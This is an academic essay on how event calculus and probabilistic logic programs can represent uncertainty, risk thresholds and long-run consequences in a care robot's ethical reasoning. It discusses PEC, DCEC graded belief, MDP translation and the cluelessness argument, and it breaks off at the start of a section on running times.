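A care robot rarely knows as much as the agent in a trolley problem, which knows exactly who will die if it acts and who will die if it doesn't. The robot may be unsure whether a drug will work, whether a visitor heard its warning or whether a patient has a fever, and each of these doubts can affect what it ought to do.

The basic event calculus derives one definite future from an initial state and a set of actions. If an effect law specifies that a treatment kills, the patient dies every time. A modeller can allow for several outcomes with a choice rule:

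```
happens(give,0).
1 { happens(cure,1); happens(kill,1); happens(null,1) } 1 :- happens(give,0).
```

The two 1s require exactly one of the three events to occur, so the program has three answer sets. The patient recovers in one, dies in another and is unaffected in the third. The answer sets don't include probabilities, so the solver would return the same three whether the treatment killed one patient in five or one in a million.

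Releasing fluents from inertia can also multiply the number of models an agent has to keep. *An Event Calculus Production Rule System for Reasoning in Dynamic and Uncertain Domains* (Patkos, Plexousakis and colleagues, 2015) describes a program called Cerbere that keeps a separate model for every combination of values the released fluents could have. Cerbere discards any model that a sensor report contradicts. With 20 released yes-or-no fluents, there could be over a million models at a single time point, though Patkos and colleagues consider such cases unusual in practice.

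### Death rates as headcounts

Berreby and colleagues avoid the problem in their medical dilemma by converting rates into numbers of people. Alpha has a 20% death rate, so the program contains an event that kills exactly 20 of 100 patients. If each patient independently had a 20% risk of dying, a group of 100 would have exactly 20 deaths only about one time in ten.

This hardly matters for Alpha and Beta, because the average is the same either way, but it matters for Gamma because 30 of its 50 cures need an organ from a patient the treatment has killed. In the headcounts, the numbers of donors and recipients are equal. If the patients' outcomes are independent, some groups will have more recipients than donors. On average, about three patients in every 100 would then die for lack of an organ, which lowers Gamma's expected total from +20 to about +14.

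Now suppose that the doctor has to choose a treatment for one new patient. Many others are receiving the same treatments, so we can assume that organs are available. The expected value of a treatment is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a cure counts as +1 and a death as −1, the results are as follows:

| Treatment | Cured | Dies | Unaffected | Expected value |
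|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15% | 20% | 65% | −0.05 |
| Beta | 30% | 25% | 45% | +0.05 |
| Gamma | 50% | 30% | 20% | +0.20 |

These are the old totals divided by 100, so the ranking does not change. Act utilitarianism still selects Gamma, and the principle of benefits versus costs still rejects Alpha. But if she were the only patient, there would be no donors, and Gamma would have a 20% chance of curing her and a 60% chance of killing her. Beta would then be the best choice.

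Other principles no longer give a single verdict on each treatment after this change. The code of conduct forbids any action that causes a killing. It ruled out all three treatments with headcounts, but with one patient and the choice rule above, it forbids each treatment in one answer set and permits it in the other two.

The principle of the least bad consequence also stops working, although Berreby and colleagues recommend it for decisions under uncertainty. They justify it with a "bad-luck" assumption that every action will turn out as badly as it can. With headcounts, the principle selected Alpha, which has the fewest deaths. With one patient, the worst outcome of every treatment is one death, so the principle permits all three, however much their risks differ. If the doctor could also leave the patient untreated, the principle would forbid all three, because the patient's disease is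 hard to live with but not fatal.

### When a risk of death is too high

A modeller who applies a ban on killing to several possible futures has to decide how to combine them. The ban could forbid an action if death is possible, only if death is certain, or if the probability of death exceeds a threshold. The first two options work without probabilities, since an ASP solver can compute which conclusions hold in at least one answer set and which hold in all of them.

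| Treatment | Forbidden if death is possible | Forbidden if death is certain | Forbidden above 22% | Forbidden above 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | yes | no | no | no |
| Beta | yes | no | yes | no |
| Gamma | yes | no | yes | yes |

If the mere possibility of harm is enough to forbid an action, the ban also covers routine surgery, vaccination and driving a patient to hospital. It would also forbid a drug if a modeller carefully included a one-in-a-million side effect, but permit the same drug if the modeller left it out. Requiring certainty of harm is far too lenient, because it would allow someone to play Russian roulette on a stranger with five of the six chambers loaded.

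A threshold avoids both extremes, but the verdict depends largely on where it is set. At 22% it permits only Alpha, the one treatment that does more harm than good on average, so a doctor who also applied the principle of benefits versus costs could not give any treatment. The data may also be too imprecise for such fine distinctions. If each rate came from a trial with 100 patients, 20 deaths would be compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%, so the trials couldn't establish that Alpha is safer than Beta.

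The modeller must also decide what to compare the risk with. Suppose that a patient has a 50% chance of dying without an operation and a 25% chance with it. A threshold of 22% forbids the operation, although it halves her risk. It makes more sense to limit the risk that the action adds:

$$P(death \mid act) - P(death \mid no\ act) > \theta$$

The ban covers only actions that raise the probability of death by more than θ. To apply it, the agent must again simulate what would happen without the action.

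Repetition causes a different problem. A robot that may take any action with a risk of killing someone below 5% can perform 69 actions that each carry a 1% risk. It is then more likely than not to kill someone, although every action was permissible. Applying the threshold to the whole series would prevent this, but a hospital that treats enough patients would then have to close. A better rule might limit the risk to each person instead of the chance that somebody dies.

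### Attaching probabilities

A threshold requires probabilities, and researchers have added them to different parts of the event calculus. *A Probabilistic Logic Programming Event Calculus* (Skarlatidis, Artikis and colleagues, 2012) attaches them to the record of events. It describes a system that recognises what people are doing in surveillance videos. The input is a set of brief activities, such as walking or standing still, each with a confidence value from the software that detected it. Event calculus rules combine these activities into longer ones such as meeting or fighting, which the system represents as fluents. For example, under one rule, someone has left an object behind if the object appears, doesn't move and is close to a person. The camera software doesn't track an object while someone is carrying it, so an object "appears" when somebody puts it down.

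The system runs on ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. ProbLog treats these facts as independent, and the probability of a conclusion is the probability that enough of them are true to prove it. Suppose that a care robot's camera detects with 60% confidence that a patient has fallen, and does so again a second later. If either detection is enough to make "fallen" true, ProbLog calculates its probability as 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. This could be far too high, because if the software mistook a coat on the floor for the patient, the second detection probably repeats the mistake.

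*Probabilistic Event Calculus for Event Recognition* (2012), from the same group, instead treats the definitions of activities as uncertain. It uses Markov logic networks, which give each rule a weight, so a definition of fighting can be useful even if it sometimes fails.

For ethics, the most important uncertainty is usually about what an action will do. *Foundations for a Probabilistic Event Calculus* (D'Asaro, Bikakis and colleagues, 2017) presents a calculus, PEC, that represents this uncertainty directly. The modeller lists the possible outcomes of an action with their probabilities, and can also assign probabilities to initial states and to whether an action takes place. Any fluent not included in an outcome keeps its value by inertia. A world is a complete course of events, and PEC keeps only the worlds in which every change has a cause. It multiplies the probabilities along each world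 to get that world's probability. The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true.

Their first example is a robot that tries to toss a coin lying heads up. The coin lands on heads with probability 0.49 and on tails with probability 0.49. With probability 0.02 the robot fails to pick it up, and it stays heads up. The probability that it shows heads afterwards is therefore 0.49 + 0.02 = 0.51.

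The visitor walking towards an open lift shaft makes a more useful example. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that she can't hear, and that she stops at a warning 80% of the time if she can. The robot warns her at times 0 and 1, and she will fall if she is still walking at time 2. Without the declarations of each fluent's values, the PEC description is:

```
initially-one-of {({Walking, Hears}, 0.9), ({Walking, ¬Hears}, 0.1)}
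Warn ∧ Walking ∧ Hears causes-one-of {({¬Walking}, 0.8), (∅, 0.2)}
Warn performed-at 0
Warn performed-at 1
```

The symbol ∅ means that nothing changes. There are four worlds:

| World | Calculation | Probability | Walking at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| she hears and stops at the first warning | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 | no |
| she hears and stops at the second | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.144 | no |
| she hears and ignores both | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.036 | yes |
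| she can't hear | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |

The probability that she falls despite two warnings is 0.036 + 0.1 = 0.136. A single warning fails with probability 0.28, so a program that treated the two warnings as independent would calculate 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.08. That is too low because a visitor who can't hear the first warning can't hear the second. For the same reason, more warnings can't reduce the risk below 10%. If the robot must keep the risk below 5%, it has to restrain her.

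D'Asaro and colleagues prove that the probabilities of all worlds add up to 1, and they implement PEC in answer set programming. However, every causal rule in this version must include an action, so there are no automatic events. The modeller would have to enter the visitor's fall as an action of the environment at time 2. Gamma's chain from a death to a transplant to a cure would need similar workarounds. PEC also needs a probability for every outcome, which is hard to obtain for rare side effects and harder for effects in the distant future. D'Asaro and colleagues suggest that other representations of uncertainty could in principle replace exact probabilities.

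### Not knowing the current state

The robot in this example can calculate the risk without finding out whether the visitor hears. To represent an agent that learns about its situation, the calculus needs to describe what the agent knows. In 2013, Rob Miller, Leora Morgenstern and Theodore Patkos proposed an epistemic event calculus based on possible worlds, in which sensing reduces the number of worlds the agent considers possible.

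Patkos and colleagues point out that reasoning with possible worlds usually requires a lot of computing. Cerbere instead stores what the agent does and doesn't know in a single knowledge base. If the agent acts without knowing whether a precondition holds, Cerbere records how the unknown facts depend on each other. Suppose a robot gives a patient a tablet that relieves pain only in people who aren't resistant to it. If the robot doesn't know whether she is resistant, it won't know whether she is still in pain afterward, but it will know that if she is, she must be resistant.

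Neither approach distinguishes a likely possibility from a remote one. An epistemic version of PEC does. D'Asaro, Raggioli and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Runtime Epistemic Probabilistic Event Calculus to Decision-making*, illustrate it with an unreliable flu test. The initial probability of flu is 0.7. The test is positive for 80% of people with flu and for 40% of people without it. After two positive results, the probability is

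$$\frac{0.7\times0.8^2}{0.7\times0.8^2+0.3\times0.4^2}=\frac{0.448}{0.496}\approx0.90$$

After two negative results the probability of flu is 0.21, and after one of each it is 0.61. The agent can also calculate in advance how likely each result is. If a hospital isolates patients only when the probability of flu is above 90%, two tests have a 49.6% chance of justifying isolation. A robot could use this figure to decide whether it should test before acting.

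They use a simplified version in a system for children with motor coordination disorders, who do their exercises as computer games. A webcam tracks whether the child is looking at the screen, and the system plays a sound if she seems distracted. The rule in their worked example is

```
PlaySound performed-at 2 if-believes (Attention, [0,0.1])
```

which plays the sound if the probability that the child is paying attention is at most 0.1. In the example this probability is 0.158, so the system stays silent, although it is 84% sure that she is distracted.

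A ban with a threshold could have the same form. For instance, the robot at the lift shaft could restrain the visitor if it thinks the probability that she can hear is at most 0.2. But the modeller still has to set the threshold by weighing an unnecessary restraint against an avoidable fall. The simplified version also gives up reasoning about the past to run faster. It can't use a later test result to revise its belief about whether a patient was ill an hour ago, which would be a serious limitation in judging responsibility.

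### Degrees of belief in DCEC

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their version of the doctrine of double effect cannot handle uncertainty. An agent in DCEC either believes something or doesn't. *Strength Factors* (2017) presents an uncertainty system for the family of logics that includes DCEC, where there had been very little earlier work on uncertainty. Such a system replaces B(a, t, φ) with a graded operator, B^σ(a, t, φ), where σ is the strength of agent a's belief that φ. In 2020, Michael Giancola, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Carlos Varela published a conference paper on ethical reasoning for autonomous agents under uncertainty.

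The strength of a belief can be a level on a scale, such as "likely" or "beyond reasonable doubt", instead of a probability, so the modeller doesn't have to invent exact figures. However, beliefs graded this way are difficult to combine. One simple rule makes a conclusion as strong as its weakest premise. Suppose that a robot considers it very likely, for each of 100 patients, that the patient isn't allergic to a drug. By this rule, it also considers it very likely that none of them is allergic. If "very likely" means 99% and the cases are independent, the probability that none is allergic is only about 37%.

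Turning strong beliefs into plain ones has the same result. If 99% is enough for belief, the robot believes that each individual patient isn't allergic. Because agents in DCEC believe everything that follows from their beliefs, the robot then believes that the drug is safe for the whole ward. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, after the example of someone who believes that each individual lottery ticket will lose and so concludes that no ticket will win.

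Unlike PEC, DCEC can represent one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs. With graded belief, a robot could think it likely that a nurse is certain the patient has had her tablet. This would be useful to the adjudicator agent that Bringsjord and colleagues describe, since some of the reports it receives from other agents are second-hand. If two reports conflict, the strength of each source's belief gives the adjudicator a reason to prefer one.

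### Ethical and other uses

Most research on uncertainty in the event calculus has had other aims than ethics:

| Work | What is uncertain | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Skarlatidis and colleagues | which events occurred | recognising activities in videos |
| *Probabilistic Event Calculus for Event Recognition* | definitions of activities | recognising activities |
| D'Asaro and colleagues, 2017 | initial state, effects, actions | small examples, including a course of antibiotics |
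| D'Asaro and colleagues, 2022 | also what the agent believes | adjusting children's exercise games |
| Patkos and colleagues | facts unknown to the agent | monitoring smart buildings |
| Graded belief in DCEC | strength of beliefs | ethical problems, among others |

The exercise games involve patients' welfare, but the system follows a therapeutic strategy and doesn't test its actions against an ethical principle. Of the approaches in the table, only graded belief in DCEC has been used in machine ethics.

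Outside the event calculus, *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, by Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, adds probabilities to trolley problems using a logic programming language called P-log. The system can help an agent choose, and it can also judge someone else's choice on incomplete evidence, as a court does. The agent doesn't know what will happen, whereas the court may know what happened but not what the agent believed or intended. According to *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025), combining sophisticated ethical theories with systems that learn in a single architecture is still an open challenge.

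### Decision processes

Decision theory already handles risk, so critics can fairly ask why anyone should add probabilities to the event calculus. The standard decision-theoretic model, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a numerical reward for each such step. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and standard algorithms find the policy with the highest expected reward. In a partially observable version (POMDP), the agent can't see the state directly, so it updates a probability for each state as it makes observations. A hospital could give a patient's death a large negative reward and use the algorithm to choose the agent's actions.

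*A Translation of Probabilistic Event Calculus into Markov Decision Processes* (Xu, D'Asaro and Dickens, 2025) treats the two approaches as complementary. The probabilistic event calculus (PEC) can predict the results of a given course of action, but it has no goals or preferences, so it can't find the best one. The paper translates a PEC description into a Markov decision process (MDP) with one state for each combination of fluent values. An MDP normally requires one action at every step, so the translation counts doing nothing as an action and each combination of simultaneous actions as one action. The modeller then adds rewards, for example for a patient's recovery, and a learning algorithm finds a policy. The paper demonstrates this on a logistics problem.

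Their program then translates the policy back into readable PEC rules. It keeps the rules short by including in each condition only the fluents needed to distinguish a state from the others that can arise at the same time. As a result, a rule may not show the reason for an action. If the lights happen to be on in every state where the visitor is still walking, and off in every state where she has stopped, the program could produce the rule "restrain her if the lights are on".

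The main reply to the critics is that an MDP doesn't record how an outcome came about. Suppose one patient recovers because Gamma worked, and another because she received an organ from someone Gamma killed. If both end up in the state "cured", the model treats them alike from then on. A reward can depend on the last step, but not on earlier events. The modeller can solve this by adding a variable such as `organ_from_victim` to the state, but has to know in advance which parts of the history will matter morally. Such a variable is close to the hand-written labels that Berreby and colleagues wanted to avoid.

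A world in PEC, by contrast, contains every action and state from beginning to end. A program could apply general causal rules to each world and add up the probabilities of the worlds in which a harm serves as a means. None of the probabilistic systems described here does this. PEC alone wouldn't be enough, because its rules can list "one patient dead, another cured" as a single outcome without specifying whether the death led to the cure.

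Govindarajulu and Bringsjord briefly sketched in 2017 how to add a double-effect check to a POMDP. They identify two obstacles. States in a POMDP have no parts, so the check can't separate good effects from bad ones, and the agent's only goal is to maximise reward, so the model contains no specific intentions. Their solution to the first is to describe each state by a set of variables and to define its reward as a sum:

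$$reward(s)=\sum_i \mu(s_i \rightsquigarrow v)$$

Here μ is the utility of variable sᵢ having value v in state s. The modeller solves the second problem by specifying goal states, which the check treats as the agent's intentions.

The sketch doesn't explain how to tell whether one effect is a means to another in such a model. The definition given for planners counts an effect as a means to a later one if some action in the plan needs the first effect and a later action produces the second. This is too broad. If a robot accidentally wakes a patient, talks to her because she is awake and then waters the plants, waking her counts as a means to watering the plants. The sketch also doesn't specify how likely a harm must be before the check takes it into account.

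Risk makes it more important to represent intentions separately. Suppose that a man shoots at his aunt from a distance to inherit her house, with a 10% chance of hitting her. A ban on killing with a probability threshold of 22% permits the shot. If he misses, nobody is harmed, so a rule that infers intentions from the causal chain does not prohibit the shot either, even though he intended to kill her. Condition F3b, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord print it, would also permit a shot that misses, because it checks only an action's actual bad effects. To prohibit the shot whether or not it hits, the condition would have to cover every harm the agent intends.

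## Distant consequences

Probabilities help only with outcomes the modeller has thought of. The trolley cases end within a few time steps, so a modeller can list nearly everything that matters, but a care robot's decision can affect a patient for years. The longer the simulated period, the more the verdict depends on what the modeller left out, where the simulation stops and what other people choose to do.

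### Facts that never expire

Suppose a robot finds a patient unconscious in a room that is filling with smoke, and carries her out. Besides the general rules from the tablet program, the model needs only three lines:

```
time(0..1000).
initiates(rescue, safe).
happens(rescue,1).
```

The program derives that she is safe at time 2 and, by inertia, that she is still safe at time 1000, almost three years later if each time point is a day. Both conclusions have the same status in the program, although only the first is well supported. The program can't derive any event that ends her safety, so, using negation as failure, it treats her safety as permanent. This is justified only if the modeller has listed every kind of event that could endanger her and every occasion on which one occurs. Adding a law that a relapse ends her safety makes no difference unless a relapse is also listed among the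 events or the program can derive one from other facts.

The assumption that nothing unlisted happens does little harm over a few steps. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that something unlisted makes a safe person unsafe. The conclusion that she is still safe is then 99% reliable after one day, 90% after ten and 37% after a hundred, but the program's output doesn't show this decline.

Inertia also treats all facts alike, whether they are permanent, like a death, or temporary, like a bruise. If the robot bruises the patient while carrying her and the modeller forgets to include healing, the bruise counts as a harm at every later time point. An incomplete list of events can therefore make an action look better or worse than it is.

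### Missing effects and missing preconditions

The list of effects is just as hard to complete. The ramification problem is how to represent an action's indirect effects without listing each one. When the robot carries the patient out, it may leave a fire door open, which lets smoke into the corridor and puts other patients at risk. A modeller could list all of these as effects of the rescue, but would have to do the same for every other action that opens the door.

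Attaching distant effects directly to actions can also distort the moral verdict. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* criticises trolley models in which a person's death is a built-in effect of pulling the lever, because this makes pulling the lever much like shooting someone. It recommends that the action change only the trolley's movement and that general laws determine the rest. In the hospital, one law about smoke and open doors would then cover every action that opens a door, but the modeller still has to think of that law. In the discrete event calculus, each link in the chain also takes at least one time step, so a harm ten links away can't occur in a simulation of five steps.

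The qualification problem is the difficulty of stating every precondition for an event to occur or have its usual effect. An ambulance arrives after a call unless the road is flooded, the address is wrong, the crew is on strike or something else prevents it. If Berreby and colleagues' rules omit a precondition, an automatic event can occur in the model when it wouldn't in reality. If an outcome depends on 20 such events, each with an independent 95% chance of going as the model predicts, the chance that all of them do is about 36%.

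Negation as failure makes exceptions easy to add. The modeller can include the condition `not abnormal(E,T)` in the general rule for automatic events and then write a separate rule for each exception:

```
abnormal(ambulance_arrives,T) :- holds(road_flooded,T).
```

This spares the modeller from rewriting the general rule, but an exception that nobody has thought of still has no effect.

A missing fact can change the moral question as well as the prediction. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of an agent deciding whether to make a vaccine compulsory. At first the conflict is mainly between personal liberty and collective safety. The reasoning changes if a significant part of the population is allergic to the vaccine, and changes radically if most of the allergic people share a gender or ethnicity. They think existing systems are still far from handling such complexity, and their own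 framework assumes that every problem is discrete and deterministic.

### Verdicts that change with the horizon

A simulation has to stop somewhere. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's double-effect test, condition F2 requires the total utility up to the horizon H to exceed a threshold. Suppose that a painful operation has a one-off cost of 10 on the first day and a benefit of 1 on every day from then on. After five days, the total is 5 − 10 = −5, so the operation fails. After 20 days, it is 20 − 10 = +10, so the operation passes. Now suppose that an implant fails on day 25 and the patient needs a second operation, at a cost of 20:

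| Horizon | Benefit so far | Harm so far | Total | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5 | 10 | −5 | fails |
| 20 days | 20 | 10 | +10 | passes |
| 25 days | 25 | 30 | −5 | fails |
| 40 days | 40 | 30 | +10 | passes |

Changing the length of the time steps can change the verdict even when the period stays the same. If the modeller divides the first five days into 20 steps of six hours and leaves the benefit at 1 per step, the total rises from −5 to +10. Utilities assigned per step therefore have to be reduced in proportion to the step length.

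Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that increasing H gives stronger versions of the doctrine. This is true of the conditions against intended harm and harm as a means, because with a longer horizon they are checked at more time points, but the table shows that it isn't true of F2. They also suggest that H could be infinite. The logic may allow this, but if the benefit of 1 per day never ends, it eventually outweighs any one-off harm. Because of inertia, a benefit never ends unless the modeller includes something that ends it.

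Their trolley scenarios also depend on the horizon. Counting time points of death as before gives these totals:

| Horizon | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | +3 | 0 |
| 6 | +4 | +1 |
| 10 | +8 | +5 |

With their threshold of 0.5, the push fails F2 up to a horizon of 5 and passes from 6 onwards. More worryingly, throwing the switch seems to have no victim at a horizon of 5, because the trolley doesn't reach the person on the side track until time 6. The other conditions don't cover events beyond the horizon either, so the agent would treat throwing the switch as harmless.

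### Effects that the action only triggers

These totals assume that F2 includes everything that follows from the action, but as printed it includes only the fluents that the action itself initiates or terminates. The care robot's tablet relieves pain only through absorption, which is a separate event, so if only pain and drowsiness have utilities, the sum is zero and giving the tablet fails F2. A longer horizon only adds more zeros. Throwing the switch has the same problem, because its direct effect is to move the trolley to another track and the deaths come later.

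The formula also adds a fluent's utility at every time point up to H, whether or not the fluent still holds, so a one-day pain with a utility of −10 would count again on each of the following days. Over 20 days, the operation would score 20 − 200 = −180. The modeller can prevent this by setting the pain's utility to zero from the second day, but would then have to work out by hand when the pain ends, which the event calculus is meant to compute.

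Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program may count more than the formula does, because it uses simulations with and without the action. Writing a comparison of the two into the formula would solve both problems:

$$\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f\in S_\alpha(y)}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in S_0(y)}\mu(f,y)\Big)>\gamma$$

Here S_α(y) contains the fluents that are true at time y if the agent performs the action, and S₀(y) those that are true if it doesn't. Triggered effects now count for exactly as long as they last, and facts that the action doesn't influence cancel out. But the modeller has to specify what would happen without the action. It may be enough to assume that the robot does nothing over five time steps, but over five years somebody else would probably have treated the patient.

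### The number of scenarios

Comparing an action with its alternatives also becomes harder as the number of later choices grows. With n yes-or-no choices, there are up to 2ⁿ possible courses of events. That is 1,024 for ten choices, and over a billion if three people each make ten. The actual number can be much lower, as in the example of Paul and the car wreck.

Berreby and colleagues' 2018 program doesn't generate every scenario in a longer story. It names each scenario after the times of the choices it overturns, so s35 overturns the choices at times 3 and 5. A scenario can have further alternatives only if the number in its name is no higher than 99. This means s35 can lead to s357, but s357 can't lead to s3579, so a scenario can overturn at most three choices. The names also become ambiguous from time 10 onwards, because s12 could refer to a choice at time 12 or to choices at times 1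 and 2.

With one independent choice at each time from 1 to 9, there are 512 scenarios. The program generates 130 of them: the actual one, 9 with one overturned choice, 36 with two and 84 with three. The missing scenarios matter because, when the program tests responsibility, it treats a choice as crucial unless it finds a scenario in which the outcome occurs without that choice.

Suppose a patient recovers because a robot called a doctor, but she would also have recovered without the call if three nurses had each chosen differently. That scenario changes four choices, which exceeds the program's limit, so the program never generates it and wrongly classifies the call as crucial. The tests of necessity can fail in the same way. A modeller could raise the limit, but the number of scenarios would then grow exponentially again. A solver that searches for a single counterexample doesn't have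 to list every scenario, though in the worst case the search can still take exponentially long.

### Consequences through other people's choices

Most distant consequences depend on other people's decisions. Suppose the rescued patient recovers, goes back to her job as a lifeguard and saves a child. Under the 2018 rules, the rescue can enable her to act but has no causal relation to the child's survival, because "enables" doesn't extend along a causal chain. Berreby and colleagues explain that extending it would require them to take a philosophical position. If one event enables an action and that action prevents a harm, it isn't obvious whether the first event also prevents the harm or we need a separate concept of "enabling to prevent".

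These cautious rules suit an assessment of blame after the event, but they leave out consequences that matter when an agent is choosing what to do. If a robot gives a visitor the key to the drug cupboard, the rules record that the robot has enabled her to open the cupboard. They don't connect the robot with the poisoning that follows, even if she had announced her plan.

The optional rule that treats enabling another person's harmful act as causing the harm closes this gap, but it sets no limit on how far causation extends. The robot's rescue would then count as causing whatever results from the patient's later actions, and from any actions those results enable. A better rule would extend causation only through choices the agent could foresee. The 2018 program can't apply such a rule because it represents neither the agent's beliefs about other people nor the likelihood of their choices.

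### The cluelessness argument

Some philosophers think that the difficulty lies deeper than any model. James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that nobody can know enough about the long-run effects of an action to judge it by its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the argument in steps, which in shortened form are:

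1. Actions that affect which people come into existence usually have enormous effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important actions do this directly, and a very large number of trivial ones lead to actions that do.
3. The foreseeable consequences of all these actions are therefore a drop in the ocean of their actual consequences.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
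5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly, and we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.
6. But we can tell that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves shows that a small act can affect who will exist. If someone helps an old woman across the road, both of them then get in other people's way at slightly different times than they otherwise would have, and those people delay others by a few seconds. Some of the people affected will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay will almost certainly mean that a different sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of helping the woman. A robot that carries a patient out of a burning ward would have the same kind of effects.

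Greaves rejects G. E. Moore's suggestion that these effects fade with time, and J. J. C. Smart's comparison of them to ripples on a pond, because the number of people whose existence depends on the action grows from one generation to the next. Greaves also argues that we can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out almost exactly. If each effect is equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of the others, the average distance of the total from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

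However, an agent can still choose the act with the higher expected value. Helping the woman might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and we have no reason to think either is more likely to do so. If we give both possibilities the same probability, they cancel out, and the comparison depends only on the foreseeable effects.

This reply relies on the principle of indifference, which requires equal probabilities for possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, which leads to contradictions in its unrestricted form. If somebody takes a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the principle gives a probability of one half that it is red when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a lower probability when the possibilities are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves replies that this refutes only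 the unrestricted principle. We rely on some version of it when we expect an unfamiliar coin to land on heads half the time, or when we interpret medical trials. She thinks that such a version clearly applies to the dictator, because every story about how helping might lead to a dictator has an equally plausible counterpart about not helping.

*Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) defends the principle less confidently, arguing that it has no independent justification but that practical rationality requires it. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about knowledge. We can't rule out the sceptic's doubts, but that doesn't show that there is no real world, and he thinks our ignorance of the future is no more damaging to consequentialism.

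The MIT notes add that a known reason doesn't become weaker because unknown ones may be stronger, since a human life is no less valuable when other lives are also at stake. They also discuss counting only the consequences that an action causes, on the view that other people's voluntary actions and coincidences break the causal chain. The 2018 rules do much the same for voluntary actions by not chaining "enables". But the notes point out that this restriction may depart too far from consequentialism, because our reasons to help famine victims don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused the famine.

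An event calculus program follows the principle of indifference automatically. An effect that the modeller hasn't listed doesn't occur in any simulation, so it contributes nothing to the comparison between options. This is reasonable in the dictator example, but not in the cases Greaves calls complex, where we have some reason to expect one option to have much better long-run effects, some reason to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two.

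Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The standard estimate of its benefits includes only the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving children also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population is better. She also mentions that governments may provide less health care when outsiders pay for it. If a modeller leaves these effects out, the program counts them as zero, although no symmetry between the options justifies this. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

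For complex cases, Greaves explores the idea that an agent should have a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Suppose distributing nets has a higher expected value than not distributing them under one function, but a lower expected value under another. A liberal criterion forbids an act only if some alternative is better under every function, so it permits both options. A restrictive criterion forbids an act if some alternative is better under at least one function, so it permits neither. A modeller could apply the same tests to several event calculus programs with different assumptions about the future, but would still have to choose between a rule that may permit too much and one that may permit nothing.

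This problem extends beyond consequentialism because, as Greaves points out, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. The doctrine of double effect does so in its proportionality condition.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a fixed horizon, which limits the number of scenarios and the period over which the list of events has to be complete. But a harm that would count in full at the horizon is ignored if it occurs even one step later, so an agent can make an action permissible by delaying the deaths it causes until after the horizon. The modeller can at least run the program with several horizons and report whether the verdict changes.

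Discounting replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. Each time point counts for a fraction δ of the one before, so a benefit of 1 per day has a finite total even if it never ends:

$$1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

With δ = 0.95 the total is 20, so the operation, which has a harm of 10, passes as long as its implant doesn't fail. With δ = 0.9 the total is only 10, and the operation does not pass. The verdict now depends on δ instead of H. Discounting also treats people at different times unequally. With δ = 0.95, 13 deaths in 50 days count about as much as one death today. A modeller could defend the discount as an allowance for unforeseen events that might end a benefit. That is a good reason to discount the patient's continued safety, but not a harm that is certain to occur.

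Coarser time steps mainly reduce the number of scenarios, but they lose detail about order and timing. With one yes-or-no choice per step, a year of monthly steps has 4,096 scenarios, whereas a year of daily steps has 2³⁶⁵. The robot's tablet takes two steps to relieve pain, so the patient waits two hours with hourly steps but two months with monthly steps. With monthly steps, a warning at the lift shaft would also happen in the same step as the fall it should prevent, and so would come too late. A modeller can use short steps for the near future and longer ones after that, but then needs different versions of the effect laws.

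An agent that replans simulates only a short period, acts, observes the result and starts again. It doesn't have to assume that a rescued patient is still safe after three years, because it can check. The modeller can support this by making "safe" expire after a day unless a nurse confirms it. Once other people have made their choices, the agent can also drop every scenario in which they chose differently. But new information comes too late if the action was irreversible, such as an amputation. Replanning also doesn't correct a horizon that is too short. If a robot looks only five days ahead and scores an operation at −5 today, it will get the same score every day and never recommend the operation, although the patient would have been better off within two weeks.

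An agent can follow some duties without forecasting. A program can check a ban on lying by looking at the action alone, however long the action's effects last. But Berreby and colleagues' code of conduct forbids actions that cause a killing, so the agent still has to simulate what its action will cause. An agent that follows only duties that require no forecast will also ignore effects that are easy to foresee. A robot whose only principle was honesty would tell a violent visitor where a patient is hiding. Hospitals could combine such duties with short simulations, which would catch the immediate dangers. Somebody still has to choose the duties, though, and if they are chosen because they lead to better results in the long run, the cluelessness argument applies to that choice as well.

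## Writing the model and running it

A hospital would need someone to describe its wards in logic and a program that could reason from that description before the robot had to act, even if the hospital used only short simulations and a few duties. Most of the evidence on whether this is feasible comes from small dilemmas or from uses outside ethics.

### Running times

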